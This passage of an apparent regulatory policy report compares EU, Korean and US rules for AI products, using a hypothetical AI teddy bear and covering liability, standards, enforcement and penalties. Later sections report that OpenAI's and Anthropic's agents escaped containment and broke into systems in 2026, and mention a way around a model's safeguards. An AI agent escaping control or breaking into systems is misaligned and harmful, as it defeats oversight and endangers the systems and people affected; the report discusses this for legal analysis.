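Suppose a Dutch company launches a similar bear in March 2027 for six-year-olds. The bear sends the child's speech over Wi-Fi to an American developer's language model and reads the answer aloud. Leaving aside general rules on chemicals, batteries, data access and consumer contracts, these EU laws apply:

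| Law | Who must act | What the law requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Safety Directive | Toy maker | Assess and test the bear, add the CE mark | Now; a stricter regulation replaces it in August 2030 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Toy maker, importers, shops | Control risks that the toy rules omit; report accidents | Now |
| Radio Equipment Directive | Toy maker | Secure the Wi-Fi connection and the child's data | Now |
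| Cyber Resilience Act | Toy maker | Report exploited security flaws; later, build in security | Reports now; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Toy maker; model developer if it handles the data | Have a lawful basis for recording children; assess privacy risks | Now |
| AI Act, rules for all AI systems | Toy maker | Disclose the AI, mark synthetic speech, never exploit a child's age to cause serious harm | Now |
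| AI Act, rules for models | Model developer | Give the toy maker technical information | Now |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Toy maker | Meet the full requirements if the bear qualifies | 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Toy maker and model developer | Compensate injured people | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The bear is high-risk only if its AI is either a safety component or the toy itself, and toy law also requires an outside assessment. The AI is likely a safety component, even if the company says it only provides entertainment, because the Omnibus counts AI as one if its failure would endanger health, and a bear that sends a child to find matches has failed in that way. Toy law also likely requires an outside assessment, because existing toy standards cover hazards like loose parts and flammable fur, not conversation. The company should therefore plan for the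 high-risk rules, although they may not apply to bears already on sale by August 2028.

Several of these laws ask for similar documents:

| Document | Laws that ask for it | Whether one version is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Toy, radio, cybersecurity and high-risk AI rules | Yes, with a section for each law |
| Declaration of conformity | The same four | Yes |
| Risk assessment | The same four, plus data protection | Partly; the privacy assessment has its own questions |
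| Instructions and warnings | Toy, radio, cybersecurity and high-risk AI rules | Yes, in one leaflet |
| Incident report | Product-safety, cybersecurity, data-protection and high-risk AI rules | No; deadlines and recipients differ |

Under the Omnibus, a high-risk product that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, which reduces duplicate compliance work.

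Suppose a child asks the bear what is inside it. The bear tells her to open the back and taste the battery, and she is badly injured. The company must promptly report the accident through the EU's online product-safety portal. Her parents can sue on her behalf and ask for the conversation logs, the bear's standing instructions and the company's test results. A warning on the box won't protect the company from liability, because the directive treats the foreseeable behaviour of children as part of ordinary use.

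If the model was itself defective, the parents can claim the full amount from either the toy maker or the model developer. But if the developer proves that the fault came from the toy's design, for example because the toy maker ignored a warning that the model was unsuitable for young children, only the toy maker pays. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the child. The toy maker should therefore agree with the developer in advance on who pays for a faulty model, and should forbid the developer to replace the model without notice.

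The same bear is subject to fewer AI duties in Korea because toys are not on the high-impact list. It still needs the ordinary safety tests for children's products and a notice that it uses generative AI. In California, SB 243 would probably cover the bear if it remembered the child and built a relationship over many conversations.

### Whether AI fits product law

A toy laboratory can test whether a teddy bear's eye comes off by pulling on it with a force of 90 newtons. If the eye holds, the eyes on other bears from that factory will probably hold too. Conversation is harder to test, because a bear with an AI chatbot can refuse to discuss matches one day and explain where to find them the next. The chatbot also has no fixed purpose, so a child may use it as a friend, a teacher or a doctor, and nobody can test every question she might ask.

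Product law already covers open-ended products. A kitchen knife has thousands of uses, but its manufacturer has to consider only those it can reasonably foresee. For an AI teddy bear, these clearly include children asking about fire, medicine and sex. This approach works less well for a general chatbot, whose foreseeable uses include almost everything people do with words, but a court can still ask whether the developer tested for the most obvious dangers.

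Change after sale is a more practical problem, because a certificate describes the version tested and the model developer might replace that version a month later. Liability rules deal with this well by keeping the manufacturer responsible for software it controls. Safety law deals with it less well because a notified body can't examine every update. A toy maker can reduce the problem by requiring a fixed model version in its contract and repeating its own tests before accepting a new version.

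The argument for using product law is that its tools already exist. Officials know how to order recalls, laboratories can audit technical files, and courts can divide damages between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that no rule mentions. If a better filter costs €2 million a year and prevents four injuries costing €800,000 each, a company that must pay for every injury saves €1.2 million by installing it. But if only one victim in four wins compensation, the company saves money by leaving the filter out. Rules on evidence affect how many victims win, so they affect safety as well as fairness to victims.

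Product law is least suited to addressing harm to people's rights. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the institutions behind the AI Act focus on how products work in the market, rather than on hearing cases about fundamental rights. Inspectors experienced in testing household appliances may have little idea how to judge whether a hiring tool is biased. The Omnibus helps somewhat by letting equality bodies and similar authorities obtain AI documentation through market inspectors, but this access doesn't compensate applicants rejected by a biased tool.

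Legislators can keep using product law for toy bears and factory robots, where the main danger is physical injury and the legal tools have worked for decades. For AI that makes decisions about people, they need to give those affected a direct legal claim, with the same access to evidence that parents have when a toy injures their child. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been a modest start toward such a claim.

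## Proving compliance and enforcing the duties

A company can show that its AI complies with the law by declaring it, following a recognised standard, paying an outside body to assess the product, or undergoing regular audits. A more independent assessor is less likely to overlook the company's faults. Most AI rules today rely on the company's own declaration, and officials' powers to act on a false one vary widely between regimes.

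### The company's own declaration

When the EU's high-risk rules start to cover exam-marking tools in December 2027, the developer in the earlier example will assess its own tool. It will sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark, register the tool in an EU database and keep the technical documentation for ten years. No outsider has to examine the tool before schools use it. Providers of hiring and credit tools follow the same procedure. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and their providers can usually avoid one by following harmonised standards.

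Self-declaration is cheap, and it makes one named company responsible for the result. It works well for kettles because customers soon notice a faulty one. Pupils cannot easily spot 90 wrong marks among 20,000, so a mistaken declaration about the exam tool could go unchallenged for years.

### Equivalent measures in Korea

Article 34(3) of Korea's AI Basic Act lets an operator of high-impact AI rely on work it has done under other rules. In the translation Park gives, the operator is "deemed" to have met the Act's duties if it has taken equivalent measures "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". This provision appears to be the basis for the exemptions described earlier, such as the one for self-driving cars that comply with the law for their sector.

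Korea's "deemed" is stronger than the EU's "presumed". An EU official can rebut a presumption with evidence that the product doesn't meet the requirements. A Korean official can dispute whether the operator took the equivalent measure, but if it did, the official probably can't dispute compliance.

The drawback is that only measures recognised by the decree count, so a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, might still have to show separately that it met each Korean duty. Park argues that Korea should use international industry standards more, which can keep rules flexible without leaving the duties vague. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be useful evidence of good procedures, but it would not show how many exam papers a tool marks wrongly.

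### Europe's late standards

A European standard gives companies the presumption of conformity only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for the high-risk standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the second deadline as August 2025, while a Council of the EU document gives August 2026. The bodies missed both dates for all but one of the main standards.

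That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The table compares it with the main drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. European Parliament Research found in October that the other standards were still in development.

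| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Drafts |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

A provider that follows EN 18286 today can claim the presumption of conformity for its management system, but not for the quality of its data or the security of its product.

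The missing standards were one official reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels only gained time. This is a little harsh, because companies can't design to standards they don't have. But the criticism will look right if the main standards arrive in late 2027 and leave developers a few weeks to apply them.

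To speed up delayed AI standards, the standards bodies now let them skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation will then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A company could therefore build its product to the first version and soon have to revise the product. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

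Finished standards will still leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management*, a description of the draft by the German standards body DIN.

By October, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the Code of Practice instead, but signing the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

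### Outside assessors and auditors

Notified bodies carry out outside assessments in the EU. National authorities approve these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them, so a strict assessor risks losing customers.

An assessor that reads only documents can also miss a serious fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and didn't test the implants or inspect the business records. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law then in force imposed no general duty to do either, although a notified body had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Medical-device law has since added unannounced visits. The equivalent for AI would be to run new tests on the version customers use.

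Illinois's annual independent audits of frontier developers start in 2028. Unlike an assessment before sale, they can catch a developer that becomes careless after a launch. They are also much better than self-declaration for checking facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether a developer ran a test it had promised.

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with the company's own safety framework can confirm only that the company kept its promises. If the framework sets no measurable limit, a careless developer may pass the audit. These audits will be most useful if auditors report which promises were too vague to check.

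### What officials can demand and stop

Korea's science ministry can investigate suspected breaches of certain duties. Article 40 of the Act lets its officials enter a company's offices and examine ledgers and documents, Asia Business Daily reported before the law passed. The newspaper also reported that the draft decree let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence or if a complaint was made for personal gain. If the ministry finds a breach, it can order the operator to stop or correct it.

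These powers are harder to use against a company with no office in Korea, so large foreign operators must appoint a local representative. According to the International Trade Administration, the duty applies above any one of these thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
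- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

EU officials have much stronger powers. National authorities can demand a high-risk system's documents and training data, and its source code if they cannot check the system otherwise. They can order a provider to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had similar powers over general-purpose models, and can test a model and restrict its sale.

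Stopping an AI agent may be harder than recalling a product, because copies can keep running on other companies' computers. *The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping systems in only seven. None fully covered how companies and officials should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may restart. The study also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent. These were only reported incidents, so the rate for all AI harm may differ.

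### The price of a breach

The table shows the maximum penalties for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion.

| Regime | Breach | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned practice | 7% of turnover: €700 million |
| EU | Duties for general-purpose models, high-risk systems or marking | 3% of turnover: €300 million |
| EU | Misleading information to national authorities or notified bodies | 1% of turnover: €100 million |
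| California | SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Korea | Three specified breaches | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A company of this size takes in revenue equal to the maximum Korean fine in about a minute. The ministry can impose the fine on only three grounds, which Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists as failing to tell users in advance about the AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order.

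The duties for high-impact AI are not on that list. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirms that an operator that neglects these duties faces a fine only if it then defies an order. A company could therefore go a year without a risk plan and avoid a fine by writing one the day after the ministry's order arrives.

Such a lenient system is reasonable for a start-up that misread a confusing statute, and an order to fix a product can cost far more than any fine. But a company that cares only about money will ignore the order if the penalty for doing so is less than the cost of complying, as when retraining a model costs $2 million and the penalty is $20,000. The risk of bad publicity and lost government contracts will probably do more than the penalty to make large companies obey.

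The EU's percentages are maximum fines, and officials must consider how serious the breach was. Even so, a 5 percent chance of a €300 million fine has an expected cost of €15 million, enough to justify a large compliance department.

### Korea's grace period and planned reform

The Korean ministry's grace period of at least a year covers corrective orders as well as investigations and fines, Shin & Kim report. The ministry will still investigate serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses, according to Park. A National Assembly member's bill to postpone the Act's enforcement for three years failed to win committee support.

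The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027 and may last longer. *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* (박종진, 2026) reported in December that the government still has to consider calls for an extension. The duties still apply during this period, so a company that waits until it ends to start keeping records will already be in breach.

The same article describes draft reforms from the ministry's working group, which met for about eight months under Lee Sang-yong, a professor at Konkuk University. The group would clarify the overlapping terms for developers, AI-using operators and users. It would keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum, and rely on current law and new guidelines for AI agents. Clearer terms would solve a problem for employers and resellers, who now depend on a disputed guideline to know whether they have any duties.

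The group's case for minimal regulation is weaker. It relied partly on the absence of notable problems so far, but the ministry has deferred most of the investigations that would find them. Members also noted that no other jurisdiction has rules specifically for agents, but the escapes of 2026 are a good reason to introduce some.

The national AI strategy council also wants to clarify existing rules for companies before adding new duties. 김 reports one exception: the government should legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives or rights that current law can't handle. Members of the National Assembly may not wait for such a danger, as they introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term.

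### The Commission's first big test

The first major test of the Commission's new powers will probably involve OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

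Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the break-ins by both companies' agents. The exemption has the sensible purpose of letting a laboratory try out a dangerous idea without first meeting the rules for a finished product.

The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, or a later version of one. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model after further training by the same provider, so the Commission could argue that the model had reached the market before the test began. That argument would fail for an entirely new model. The answer may therefore depend on each model's training history, which is unrelated to how much harm its agents caused.

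Timing also complicates enforcement. European Parliament Research notes that the duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. The known break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined a company for a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as inadequate security, or for misleading answers to its questions.

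If the exemption does apply, legislators should narrow it. A laboratory could still test whatever it likes inside a secure environment, but would have to meet all the security and incident reporting duties once an agent gets out.

### Who could block a model in the United States

The US government has already forced two models off the market without an AI safety statute. *The Law of Stop* recounts that on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

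Anthropic argued that the problem was narrow and already known. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a filter against the method. The episode shows that officials can act quickly with export controls. But a company can learn little from those controls about what it must prove, and they would not obviously help against a model that endangers only Americans.

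Three proposals in Congress would create a clearer process, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
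| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

The main choice is who bears the risk when regulators are slow or uncertain. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until officials approved it, so a slow regulator could hold back a safe and useful product. If officials can block a model only after release, the public bears the risk while they gather evidence. Prior approval makes more sense for dangers that no recall can undo, such as published weights that help people make biological weapons. It would be excessive for a small update to a chatbot's writing style. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time companies may have released several new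 generations of models.

### Whether the duties change what companies do

When companies apply a legal duty to themselves, there may be little public evidence that they comply, as happened in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13.

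The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tools are covered, and one that decides they aren't has nothing to publish. Korea's rules on high-impact AI also start with the company's own classification, so Korean officials could have the same problem.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

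Promises without legal force also have a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. They averaged only about half the available points, though OpenAI scored 83 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights. Some may have had good security that they kept private, so the study is better evidence about openness than about safety.

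Neither study measures the effect of the newer laws. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says it is too early to tell how well such requirements work. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without the duties, but nearly all large developers sell in the same markets.

Theory suggests that a badly placed rule can do harm even if everyone obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company, the adapter, that turns it into a product. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the adapter can then add safety. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

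Here is a simple case using the model's equations, with revenue of 4 for each unit of safety and an equal split:

each company's profit = 2 × final safety − (safety it adds)²

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Final product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
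| Model must reach 1.2 and final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A minimum safety score of 1.6 makes the product less safe, even though it already scores 2.0 without the minimum. The developer knows that the adapter must bring even a completely unsafe model up to 1.6, so it stops spending on safety and makes more money, while the adapter does all the safety work. With suitable minimums for both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without regulation.

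The result depends on treating safety as a single number and assuming that both companies obey the rule and that the adapter can repair whatever the developer neglected. But a small firm often can't remove a dangerous ability from another company's AI model. The harmful effect of a weak rule also requires a developer that would have spent something on safety without it. That is plausible when customers pay for safety, as hospitals might, but less so for fairness in hiring software, where the employer pays and the rejected applicant bears the harm.

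The model still gives legislators a good reason to regulate both companies. EU law does this, although its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Korea could end up closer to the second row of the table if it keeps rules for general-purpose AI to a minimum but imposes the full set of duties on companies that build high-impact products with it.
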